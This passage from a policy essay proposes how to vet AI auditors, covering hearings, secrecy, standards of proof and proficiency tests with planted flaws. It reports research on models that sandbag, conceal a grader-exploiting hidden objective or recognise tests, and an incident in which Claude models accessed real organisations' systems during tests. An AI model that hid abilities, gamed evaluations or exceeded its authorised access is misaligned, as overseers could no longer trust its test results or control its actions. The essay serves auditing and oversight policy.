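Of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment, 13 had appointed an expert because one side had none, usually because it could not pay for one. In another case, the plaintiffs claimed that a planned school for children with multiple disabilities would stand on a seismic fault. The judge could have ruled against them for lack of proof, but thought this unfair because the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the matter. The judge appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. These ruled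 out the danger, and the judge allowed construction. A developer could similarly refuse an auditor the access needed for a test, and a neutral expert could tell the presiding officer whether the missing test mattered.

The main drawback of appointed experts is that their reports and testimony strongly affect the outcome of cases, as Cecil and Willging found. Judges often found these experts through personal and professional contacts, and often spoke to them privately, usually with the parties' consent. In AI, relying on such contacts might limit the choice to a small circle of people who had all worked for developers or auditors. The rules should require a public list of candidates with their past employers, and require experts to give their advice in writing so that the auditor and objector can answer it.

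A neutral expert is also a poor substitute for an objector, who looks for the strongest case against the auditor rather than giving a best judgement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) offers a useful procedure for reviewing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each reviewer first reads the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink, and the team also develops counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case's claims are wrong. An objector could write a counter-case to an auditor's plan, explaining for example how a dangerous model might still pass the proposed tests.

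### Questioning the experts together

Once each side has an expert, a hearing could borrow the Australian practice of "concurrent evidence", also called the hot tub. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016), a judge can order the experts to meet without the parties' lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree, where they disagree and why. They may then testify together. The court's *Using the "Hot Tub"*, a paper by a judge who favours the method, describes how each expert explains the main issues, comments on the others' explanations and asks them questions. The lawyers then question the experts one topic at a time.

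The method is good at exposing hidden differences in assumptions. In one Australian case, two experts disagreed about whether to count a client's home when assessing the risk of an investment portfolio. Their joint testimony showed that one was estimating the risk to everything the client owned, while the other was estimating the risk that losses would force the client to sell the home. They then largely agreed on the analysis. Two AI specialists who disagree about a hacking test may likewise be imagining different attackers, such as a novice working alone and a skilled team with months to work.

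Concurrent evidence cannot make up for the lack of an opponent, because it requires at least two experts on the same subject. The Practice Note also warns that concurrent evidence may not help in some patent cases where the whole dispute is about conflicts within a field.

The best arrangement is probably a small public advocate's office that hires an outside specialist to write the opposing case for each hearing. Rivals and civil society groups could send the office evidence or file their own written objections. The presiding officer would appoint a neutral expert only if the specialists still disagreed about something important after meeting. A flat fee on all large developers could pay for the arrangement, provided the state collected the money and no developer could withhold it from a critic.

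### Who should make the decision

California has left it to an agency to designate auditors. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy does not mention a hearing or assign anyone to oppose an application. An agency official could decide quickly and would learn from each application. But the same agency writes the criteria and has to defend its earlier approvals, so its officials may be slow to admit that approving an auditor was a mistake.

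An administrative law judge would be more independent. These judges work in the executive branch and hear disputes such as whether a state should revoke a professional licence. California has a central office of these judges that serves many agencies. They know how to question witnesses, handle confidential evidence and explain their decisions in writing, but few could tell whether a test of a language model was sound. In many California cases, the agency can also reject or change the judge's proposed decision.

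A mixed panel would add technical knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses three-member licensing boards, typically one member experienced in running hearings and two technical experts. English judges in shipping cases have sat with experienced mariners as advisers since the sixteenth century. According to the Federal Court of Australia, a judge need not take their advice and remains responsible for the decision.

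A panel's technical members could recognise an evasive answer immediately, but they might rely on private opinions that nobody had a chance to challenge. So they should have to raise their doubts at the hearing, where the auditor can answer. Recruiting these members would be hard, since many qualified people have worked for a developer or hope to.

A court would be the most independent choice, but probably the slowest, and courts are better suited to appeals. Federal courts can decide only real disputes between opposing parties, so a judge might have no case to hear if the developer and its auditor agreed.

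A three-member panel chaired by an administrative law judge is best suited to vet auditors who test models and safeguards. Compliance audits raise more familiar questions about records and internal controls, so an administrative law judge with a technical adviser should be enough to vet the auditors who do them.

### What the auditor should file

An objector needs to see the auditor's plan well before the hearing. The application that SB 813 requires describes a firm in general and would not reveal whether it was fit for a particular audit. The code of conduct in the Australian Practice Note asks for more specific information, including the expert's assumptions, who carried out each test, and any question outside the expert's field. A filing for a vetting hearing could combine the two:

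- **The question.** "Is the model safe?" is too vague. "Can the model, without its filters, help a biology graduate produce a listed pathogen?" is specific enough to test. The auditor should also write down what it would conclude from each likely result.
- **The staff.** The filing should name the people who will do each part of the work, with their relevant experience and the hours they will spend on it.
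- **The methods.** The auditor should supply its test specifications, scoring rules and reasons for thinking that the tests measure the ability in question. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating an evaluation may require the exact prompts and a nearly identical version of the model, and that even a small change in wording can affect the results.
- **Past work and errors.** This should cover similar audits from the past five years, including conclusions the auditor withdrew and flaws that others later found. A standard form would prevent the vague lists that lawyers complain about in federal court.
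- **Access terms.** The auditor should attach its contract and the developer's instructions. It should state which version of the model it will test, for how long, what it asked to see and what the developer refused.

The list of past errors could count against honest firms, because an auditor that checks its old work will find more mistakes than one that never looks. The panel should therefore treat a hidden error as much worse than a disclosed one. SB 813 already has a similar requirement that the agency's rules for suspending an auditor take account of material misrepresentations in the auditor's application.

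Auditors should also have to correct the filing. Expert witnesses in Australia who change their minds on an important point must promptly give a supplementary report to the party that hired them. An AI auditor should have to tell the panel and the objector if the developer replaces the model or shortens the testing time.

### Keeping secrets without losing the objector

Courts handle trade secrets through protective orders, which limit who may read a document and what they may do with it. A judge may restrict the most sensitive files to outside lawyers and approved experts. In patent disputes over software, the opposing side's expert often has to read the source code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. The judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

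In a vetting hearing, the developer will mostly want to protect details of unreleased models and weaknesses in its safeguards. The auditor also has secrets to protect, such as its test questions. A developer that saw them in advance could train its model to do well on them, so the panel should be able to withhold parts of the auditor's filing from the developer.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, examines the risks of letting outsiders test closed models and describes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, or the ability to train it further. White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the developer's internal documents.

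Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access could contribute to harms such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest overall, and ordinary queries and test results as the least risky. Test results still get a high rating for accidental exposure, because a leak could reveal sensitive findings and methods. The researchers call their ratings indicative, and the ratings rest largely on published research and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the work.

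The ratings suggest that secrecy is a manageable problem for a vetting hearing. The panel and objector need the auditor's test plans, some earlier results and the access terms, but rarely the model's weights. They are therefore more likely to leak a document than to let someone steal a model. Leaks by approved outsiders do happen. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the model's weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

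Many of the precautions that Hurel and colleagues recommend would suit a hearing. They include security screening, systems that prevent users from exporting files, session logs, passwords that expire automatically and a duty to report leaks. Their report covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so a state would have to write equivalent rules for the panel, its staff and the objector. If a filing described a working way around a developer's safeguards, the auditor should tell the developer at once, and the panel should discuss the details only in closed session.

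A closed session could again leave the auditor without an opponent. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret, had a similar problem because it usually heard only from the government. In 2015 Congress told the court to keep a list of outsiders eligible for security clearance who could argue in important cases. The public advocate and its specialist could get clearance in the same way. Other objectors would receive a public version of the filing with enough detail to criticise the question, the general method and the auditor's record.

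Under SB 813, approved auditors may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their annual reports, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This rule is sensible and could also apply to filings, with the panel settling disputes over what to remove.

### Who must prove what, and how convincingly

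The auditor should have to prove its fitness, since it knows most about its own staff and methods. The developer should have to justify any limits on access, because only the developer knows the reasons for them. An objector would only need to raise a specific doubt and give reasons for it, and the auditor would then have to answer. The panel should rule on every requirement even if nobody objects, although Rule 702 does not require federal judges to do this.

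Rule 702's standard of proof, "more likely than not", means a probability above 50 percent. The National Academies note that judges use this standard for preliminary questions under most of the evidence rules. It is a general-purpose standard that was not designed for decisions that could contribute to a catastrophe.

The case for a higher standard can be put mathematically. Let *p* be the probability that the auditor is fit, *A* the harm from approving an unfit auditor, and *R* the harm from rejecting a fit one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *A* from approval and *p* × *R* from rejection, so approval is better only if *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a wrong approval is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 percent. For a catastrophic risk, the ratio could be far higher than nine.

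Proving each condition separately can also hide a large overall risk. Suppose an auditor must meet four conditions, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being true. The auditor would be found to meet each condition, but the probability that it met all four would be only about 24 percent.

The opposing argument is that rejecting an auditor may not make anyone safer. If the developer can then release its model without an audit, rejecting a fit auditor may allow a catastrophe that the auditor would have prevented. *R* is then very large too, and the threshold falls. A panel would also struggle to tell an 85 percent probability from a 95 percent one in a field with few known error rates. A very strict standard might favour the firms with the most paperwork, or exclude everyone.

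The right standard therefore depends on what happens after a rejection. If the law bars the developer from releasing the model until it finds a fit auditor, the panel should require "clear and convincing evidence" that the auditor's methods can detect catastrophic risks. American courts use this intermediate standard for some especially serious decisions, such as permanently ending a parent's rights over a child. If the developer can release the model anyway, "more likely than not" is probably enough. That standard should also be enough for the Illinois compliance audits, which do not delay a release.

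### Hearings and release dates

Leading developers now sometimes release models only weeks apart, while court procedures for difficult science can take years. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describes independent panels that judges used in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. One judge set up a national panel in 1996, and it reported in late 1998. The model to be audited would be obsolete by the end of a process that long.

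A slow hearing matters little for an annual compliance audit, which the developer can plan months ahead, but it matters much more for tests before a release. If the developer is allowed to release the model without waiting, people will use it before anyone independent has tested it. If the developer must wait, every extra day costs it money and increases the pressure on the panel to approve the auditor.

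With standing accreditation to cover general matters, a hearing might take three weeks:

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor files its plan, and the objector gets access |
| 6 | The objector files its counter-case |
| 8 | The auditor replies |
| 10 | The specialists meet and write a joint report |
| 12 | The panel holds a half-day hearing |
| 15 | The panel rules and gives reasons |

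This timetable is a guess, and it would fail if the advocate had to spend the first week looking for a specialist. The state would need a list of people who had already agreed to serve and passed security checks.

The auditor could also file while the developer is still training the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers reviews of test methods most valuable early on, when assessors can still improve the design. If a developer releases models often, one ruling could cover several models over six months, as long as the question, methods and access stayed the same. The objector would need a few days to contest each new use, because a test that worked on one model may fail on a more capable successor.

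The rules must also specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. It would be better to let the auditor start work at its own risk, with its report having no legal effect until the panel rules, than to approve or reject the auditor automatically. Testing could then continue during the hearing. Automatic approval would reward a developer for overloading the panel with documents, and automatic rejection would reward an objector for doing the same. The panel might find it harder to reject an auditor that had nearly finished, so it should rule on the auditor's plan without seeing the results.

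## Testing whether the auditor is competent

A vetting panel has to decide whether the people named in an auditor's filing would find a serious problem if there were one. Illinois, California and the European Union all ask for competent auditors, but their rules don't explain how to measure competence.

### The competence clauses

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires competence "to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Morrison Foerster summarises this as "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety", but the audit checks compliance, so a firm could reasonably argue that it mainly needs auditing skills. The Act does not require a safety expert on the audit team or set a minimum amount of experience, so an accounting firm that once hired a safety researcher for a month might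 qualify.

California's SB 813 requires the state agency to consider whether an applicant employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", according to the text on GovBuddy. The agency still has to decide how much expertise is sufficient for each kind of audit. The law is more specific about suspending auditors, and requires the agency's procedures to cover lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that reasonably calls an auditor's competence into question.

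The EU has the most detailed wording, in the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission tells developers that they can rely on this chapter to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have security protocols and agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. For evaluation teams generally, the code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

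- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience in a related one.

The code ties expertise to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is closer to a court's approach than either state law is. But it leaves the developer to judge whether an evaluator is qualified, and the developer may accept the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

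### What credentials and experience can show

Degrees and publications can help a panel rule out people who don't know the subject, but they are weak evidence that the remaining candidates would find a flaw. In Kumho, the judge excluded a well-qualified tyre expert's opinion because of his method. Nobody seems to have studied whether AI auditors with better degrees find more flaws. A publication is more useful if it describes the method the auditor plans to use and its author is on the team, because the panel can then question the author about the method's weaknesses.

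Experience is better evidence of competence, provided someone later checked the results. An auditor could complete 30 audits without learning that it had missed something important in ten of them. The panel should therefore ask, for each audit, whether a later incident, another auditor or the developer's staff revealed a problem the auditor had missed.

The past work should also resemble the proposed job. The first Illinois auditors will have no earlier Illinois audits to cite, so a panel would have to accept similar work, such as checking whether a bank followed its own rules for controlling risk. The panel would have less reason to accept years of checking hiring software for bias as proof that a firm can test a model's hacking ability.

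An impressive set of tools can also mislead a panel. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent tried to find flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into language models. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent find more flaws. The agent never used one tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Other tools produced so many false leads that the agent did worse than with ordinary conversation alone. Human auditors may use tools better, but a panel should still ask for results the team obtained with its tools.

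An auditor with poor security could leak a developer's secrets or a way around its safeguards, even if it is good at finding flaws. The panel should therefore make adequate security a condition of approval, however excellent the auditor's scientists are.

Overconfidence is also a warning sign. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide, the highest being enough to rule out significant deception by the developer. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a panel should be suspicious of any applicant that promises them.

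### Approving a team for a question

A court's ruling on an expert witness covers one person's opinion on one question, while approval under the AI rules mostly goes to organisations. SB 813 allows an AI auditor to be a person or a corporation, and the EU code also allows both, but few people could audit a frontier developer alone.

A firm can lose its competence when staff leave. Suppose California designates a firm because it employs two experts on biological weapons, and both resign a month later. Under SB 813, the firm reports changes to its application information once a year, and the first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, the firm could keep its status for most of a year with nobody able to do the work. In Illinois, the audit report must list the people involved, but the state sees the list only after the audit is finished.

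The panel should probably approve a firm with a named team for a stated question. Approving only individuals would not be enough, because the firm keeps the records, protects the developer's secrets and can be held responsible if the audit goes wrong. The panel could identify a few team members as essential. If one of them left, the firm would have to propose a replacement and give the objector a chance to respond. The firm could change junior staff freely.

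The panel should question the people who will do the work as well as the partner who will sign the report. Otherwise a firm could name a famous scientist in its filing and leave most of the testing to recent graduates. The hours listed for each person in the filing should make this harder to hide.

A team that is excellent at testing cyber abilities may be unfit to judge a developer's governance. Its members might know how to get a model to break into a network, but not how to tell whether the safety committee could delay a release or was only briefed on it. An accountant who could trace that decision through emails and minutes might not notice that the hacking test was far too easy.

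The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article by James and Chase Malackowski, describes the same split in the market. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a set of controls but still have to add technical expertise to their auditing methods. Specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company that could benefit from demand for a new profession, but their description of the market seems fair.

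The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. Chiodo claims to have audited around 30 AI companies, so the argument deserves attention, but the standard would be excessive for a narrow audit. A team that only tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks does not need an expert on every part of the model's training. It would be more practical to match the team's expertise to what the audit is testing.

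Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms lacking some of the necessary expertise could hire subcontractors or form consortia. But these groups could miss problems if they don't share their findings. A governance specialist might accept a developer's decision to release a model because the company had a filter, without knowing that the safeguard testers had already bypassed it. The filing should name someone with enough knowledge and time to combine the findings.

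### Experiments with planted flaws

Rulemakers once considered requiring forensic examiners to prove their proficiency empirically. The equivalent for AI auditors would be a blinded proficiency test, in which the tester knows which models have flaws and the auditor does not. The test would measure the auditor's detection rate, the share of real flaws it finds, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound models it wrongly reports as flawed.

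Researchers have already run such experiments. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published one in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model sought high scores from the process that graded its behaviour, even if it had to exploit that process, and further training had taught it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. That suggests skilled people can find some hidden flaws, but it does not show how often they would report a flaw in a sound model.

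In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, added models that weren't sandbagging to the test. "Sandbagging" means hiding true abilities during testing, which could lead an auditor to call a dangerous model safe. One group prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits intended to mislead the auditors. A separate team of three or four people then tried to identify which models were sandbagging.

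In the first phase, the audit team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers and internal activity, but could not train the models further. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three sound ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but its score rose only to two out of five.

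People with this background could probably meet the EU code's suggested qualifications, so the result is a strong reason not to rely on credentials alone. But it does not show how well auditors perform in general, because only one team took part, and it examined few models and had little time. The EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, while 240 person-hours is about a week and a half of work for each member of a team of four.

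The difficulty of the test also matters. In a practice round with simpler models, the team had only 40 person-hours. Its methods mostly worked, but it missed one sandbagging model. An examiner who used only those models would have thought much better of the team.

Automated auditors make larger tests possible. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues later built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Their agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best additional tool.

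The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. A regulator would have little use for a human auditor who reported ten serious flaws, nine of which did not exist. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger models would probably do better.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaws. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 kinds of flaw. An auditor could therefore pass one examiner's test and fail another's with the same skill. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which best resemble future frontier models.

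Examiners also need to check that their test models really have the flaws an auditor is supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them in another experiment. To pass, a model had to show its documented flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The other six may still have had weaker versions of their flaws, but an examiner who used them could have failed a good auditor for missing a flaw that was barely present.

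### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them with brief extra training on one behaviour, which can leave recognisable traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a flaw that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse, and so harder to detect. Auditors taking a proficiency test also know that the examiner may have planted something, so they may look for flaws they wouldn't think to look for in a real model.

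But planted flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models were trained directly to hide their abilities, as a malicious developer might do. A model that developed the habit by accident might reveal its plans in its written reasoning, but it might also be harder to catch because it could adapt when auditors tried to expose it.

An auditor's score on planted flaws is useful for comparing it with other auditors who took the same test, but it does not estimate how many natural flaws the auditor will find. An auditor that does badly even on planted flaws should have to explain why anyone should trust it with a real model.

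### Designing a proficiency test

A test with only a few models is unreliable. Suppose an auditor classifies each model correctly 90 percent of the time. With five models, it would get all five right only 59 percent of the time, so a pass mark of five would fail many good auditors. But if the pass mark were four, someone who tossed a coin for each model would pass 19 percent of the time.

A test with ten flawed models and ten sound ones would work much better. To pass, the auditor might have to find at least eight of the flaws and raise no more than two false alarms. An auditor who guessed by tossing a coin would then pass about 0.3 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent chance of judging each model correctly would pass 86 percent of the time. An auditor who reported a flaw in every model would find all ten flaws but fail because of the false alarms.

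The sandbagging team had 48 person-hours per model across both phases. At that rate, a test with 20 models would occupy six people for four weeks. That is too long for a three-week hearing, so the test belongs in the accreditation stage, perhaps repeated every year or two. The panel would then only need to check that the people who took the test are on the audit team and that the test resembled the proposed job.

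Examiners should ask auditors to state their confidence in each verdict and submit evidence for it. The audit team in the sandbagging experiment had to do both, and a referee scored its evidence for clarity. A regulator needs to know why an auditor believes a model is dangerous, and a lucky guess would be hard to defend. The test models must also stay secret. Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs for other researchers to use, so auditors could practise on those models, but an official test should use different ones.

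None of these experiments tested compliance auditors, so different jobs would need different tests:

| Job | Who the team needs | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cyber abilities | Security specialists and people skilled at getting a model's best performance | Models whose hacking ability the examiner has measured, including some that hide it |
| Testing help with biological weapons | Laboratory biologists and specialists in measurement | Model answers, some with mistakes that only an experienced biologist would notice |
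| Testing safeguards | People who regularly attack AI systems | Filters with weaknesses known to the examiner, alongside well-built ones |
| Compliance audit | Auditors who can trace decisions, and someone who understands the developer's tests | The records of a fictional developer, with planted violations |

The last test, which has the auditor check a fictional developer's records against its promises, would be the cheapest, and the examiner could be surest of the answers. The developer might have promised to test every model before release and to switch on a filter if the score exceeded 20 percent. In one set of records, staff run the test two days after the release. In another, someone raises the threshold to 25 percent just after a model scores 22. Other sets contain strange but innocent events, such as a test repeated because a computer had crashed. Illinois could prepare a test like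 this before its first audits, without waiting for a solution to the problem of hidden flaws in models.

### Would enough auditors pass?

A strict test might leave too few auditors. The sandbagging team would have failed a test that required eight correct answers out of ten. Krywko reports that it is hard to find enough qualified people, and the Malackowskis say AI auditing does not yet exist as a profession. There seems to be no public count of the firms or people able to assess frontier models, so nobody can say how many would pass.

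The first compulsory audits will not require many firms. If Illinois has six large developers to audit each year and each firm can handle two, three firms could do the work, and a few more would cover conflicts of interest. The shortage of auditors is likely to be worse for model testing, because developers release models often and each risk requires different specialists.

The EU code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one. The developer must search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The think tank interface recommended a similar four-week search in a position statement, and argued that requiring outside assessment by default would give new evaluators the certainty they need to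 enter the market.

That argument is persuasive, since few people will start a specialist firm if developers can easily avoid hiring it. But the exemption gives a developer a reason to search half-heartedly or reject demanding candidates. If there is a vetting panel, it should decide whether the search was serious and whether any candidate could have done the work. The panel could also approve a firm for the part of an audit it can do well, and require the report to state which risks nobody tested.

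If too few auditors pass, a state could temporarily lower the pass mark, as long as it publishes their scores. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and an auditor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate reports that it is sound. The chance of a flaw is then less than 3 percent. If the auditor's detection rate were only 50 percent, the chance would be 12 percent. The weaker auditor is still better than none, but officials who did not know its score could easily assume its report was as reliable as the stronger auditor's.

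## Testing whether the auditor's methods are reliable

A capable team can still propose a method that cannot answer the question, so a vetting panel must examine the team's planned work even after accepting the team.

AI auditors mainly use three methods. They test what a model can do. They try to make it misbehave, by attacking its safeguards or by giving it an opportunity to lie, cheat or disobey. They also review the developer's risk report, in which the company argues from its own evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The panel can apply the Daubert factors to each method, and also ask whether the method supports the auditor's conclusion.

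### The evidence behind a DNA program

STRmix, the program that linked Daniel Gissantaner's DNA to a gun, is a good comparison because most judges cannot check its answers themselves. Sutton (2021), writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Gissantaner*, recounts that an analyst found DNA from three people on the pistol. STRmix estimated that one person had supplied 68 percent of it, another 25 percent and the third only 7 percent, or eight or nine cells. Gissantaner's DNA matched the third person's.

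The program's ratio of 49 million to 1 meant that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner had contributed to the mixture than if he had not. It did not give the probability that he had held the gun, because his cells could have reached it indirectly, for example if he shook hands with his roommate, who then touched the gun.

The trial judge excluded the result. According to Duke Law (2020), the judge focused on the state police laboratory's failure to validate the program for samples as complex as this one. The Federal Judicial Center points out that a 7 percent share was far below a 20 percent minimum.

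The appeals court found that the evidence did cover such samples. The 99.1 percent figure for correct exclusions came from a study of 300,000 people who were not in a mixture, and most of the mistakes had low ratios. Another article compiled checks by 31 laboratories, some of them on mixtures in which one person contributed very little DNA. The Michigan laboratory had also tested its own copy of the program. One of its mixtures had a contributor who supplied 4 percent of the DNA, and another had one who supplied 26 picograms (trillionths of a gram), about half the amount on the gun.

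An AI auditor should likewise have to show that its method works in general and that it works when its own team uses it on similar cases. Evidence about similar cases goes out of date quickly in AI. A hacking test that worked well on last year's models may be far too easy for this year's.

The appeals court in Sutton was lenient about gaps in the evidence. The laboratory's data on similar samples did not include false-positive rates, but the court left that complaint to the jury. It also held that even serious deficiencies in testing do not make a method untestable. That approach makes sense when a defence lawyer will soon cross-examine the analyst in front of a jury. An AI audit has no such later stage, so the panel should insist on seeing false-positive rates, as the trial judge did.

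Other courts have followed Sutton. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, admitted results from a similar program, TrueAllele, and agreed with nearly all of Sutton's reasoning.

### Can anyone test the method?

An auditor's methods for making a model misbehave can be tested on models with planted flaws, much as STRmix was tested on DNA mixtures made in a laboratory. Such experiments have had uneven results, but they show that testing is possible.

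A second tester can repeat an ability test to see whether its scores are consistent, but that does not show whether they predict what a model can do in practice. For example, a model could get the same score each time on a set of hacking puzzles and still fail against a defended network. An auditor could partly test whether the puzzles predict success by running several models on both the puzzles and a realistic practice network. If the models that solved more puzzles did no better on the network, the puzzles would be measuring something other than the ability to attack one.

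Risk reports are the hardest to check because their claims are often vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates frontier models, but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and collect evidence about them than check the companies' claims.

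The panel could ask a reviewer to restate each important claim so that a test could prove it false. For example, the reviewer could restate "Our monitoring is effective," which is too vague to check, as "Our monitoring flags at least 90 percent of planted attempts to disable it."

### What other specialists can check

The panel shouldn't insist that an auditor's test be peer reviewed in a scientific journal. Peer review usually takes months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, and a peer-reviewed test can still be a bad one. But someone other than the auditor and the developer should have had a real chance to find mistakes in the test.

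How well a hearing can test an auditor's methods depends on what the auditor publishes. METR's ability tests draw on a collection of tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34 percent of these tasks have public solutions, as METR acknowledges, so models have almost certainly seen some of the answers during training. It was unclear how many of the tasks with public solutions were among the 97 that METR used in its benchmark. Transformer's writer could investigate because METR had put material about the tasks online, and confirmed 35 of the 46 task families. An auditor that kept everything secret would have escaped this criticism without having a better test.

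Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because outsiders could then tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to AI companies. Even METR did not release its prompts or code when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, though it did publish an appendix on its methods.

In *Gissantaner*, the trial judge wanted studies by people unconnected with the developers of STRmix. The appeals court held that publication in a peer-reviewed journal was enough, although outsiders had written at least two of the studies. The panel would do better to follow the trial judge, because an AI auditor may have written its test a month before the hearing, whereas STRmix had more than 50 published articles behind it.

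### How often the methods are wrong

METR uses its tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of four hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours. In a January 2026 note, one of the main researchers behind the measure explained that it is easily misunderstood and is not the length of time an AI can work independently (METR, 2026). The researcher still believed in the core results, but thought that many people overstated the measurements' precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. Time horizons had also grown about sixfold in nine months, so even a good estimate would soon be out of date.

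An ability test can score a model too high if the model has memorised the answers. It can score a model too low if the testers use poor prompts, give it too few tools or stop too early, or if the model hides its abilities. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the audit team identified one of the sandbagging models only after being allowed to retrain the models. When a test measures dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is usually the more serious mistake, because officials may rely on it to allow a release. The auditor should therefore report how results changed with extra effort, since a score that was still rising when the testers stopped does not show the model's limit.

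Attempts to make a model misbehave have a different weakness, because the model may recognise that it is in a test, perhaps because the situation is too artificial, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A clean result may therefore mean only that the model noticed the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it was central to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in a March 2026 review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) questioned how well Anthropic's tests could detect misbehaviour and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

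Testers can also misunderstand their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anyone who scored those tests without knowing this would have misread what the models had done. An auditor should have to check that a test environment works as intended before drawing conclusions from the results.

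Nobody seems to have measured an error rate for reviews of risk reports. An examiner could do this by giving several teams the same report with planted mistakes, such as a conclusion that the company's test results don't support, and counting how many each team finds. This would test whether reviewers can spot weak arguments, but not whether they can correctly estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

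### Standards and general acceptance

The Michigan laboratory followed guidelines from a national association of forensic laboratories, and an FBI audit confirmed this. AI auditors have much less guidance. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether they simply trained their models to do well on those tests. The EU's code of practice suggests spending 20 business days on an evaluation, but a test can take that long and still be bad.

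Without agreed standards, the auditor could write its own rules before the test and keep to them. The rules would cover how many attempts each model gets, what counts as success and when the testers stop. The panel could then at least prevent the auditor from changing the scoring after seeing the results.

General acceptance of a test is also weak evidence that it is reliable. More than 45 American forensic laboratories used STRmix at the time of the appeal, but the court also had good evidence of how often it was wrong. An AI test can become popular because it is cheap or produces a striking graph. Specialists who all use a test may still disagree about what it can establish, so the panel should ask them.

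### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

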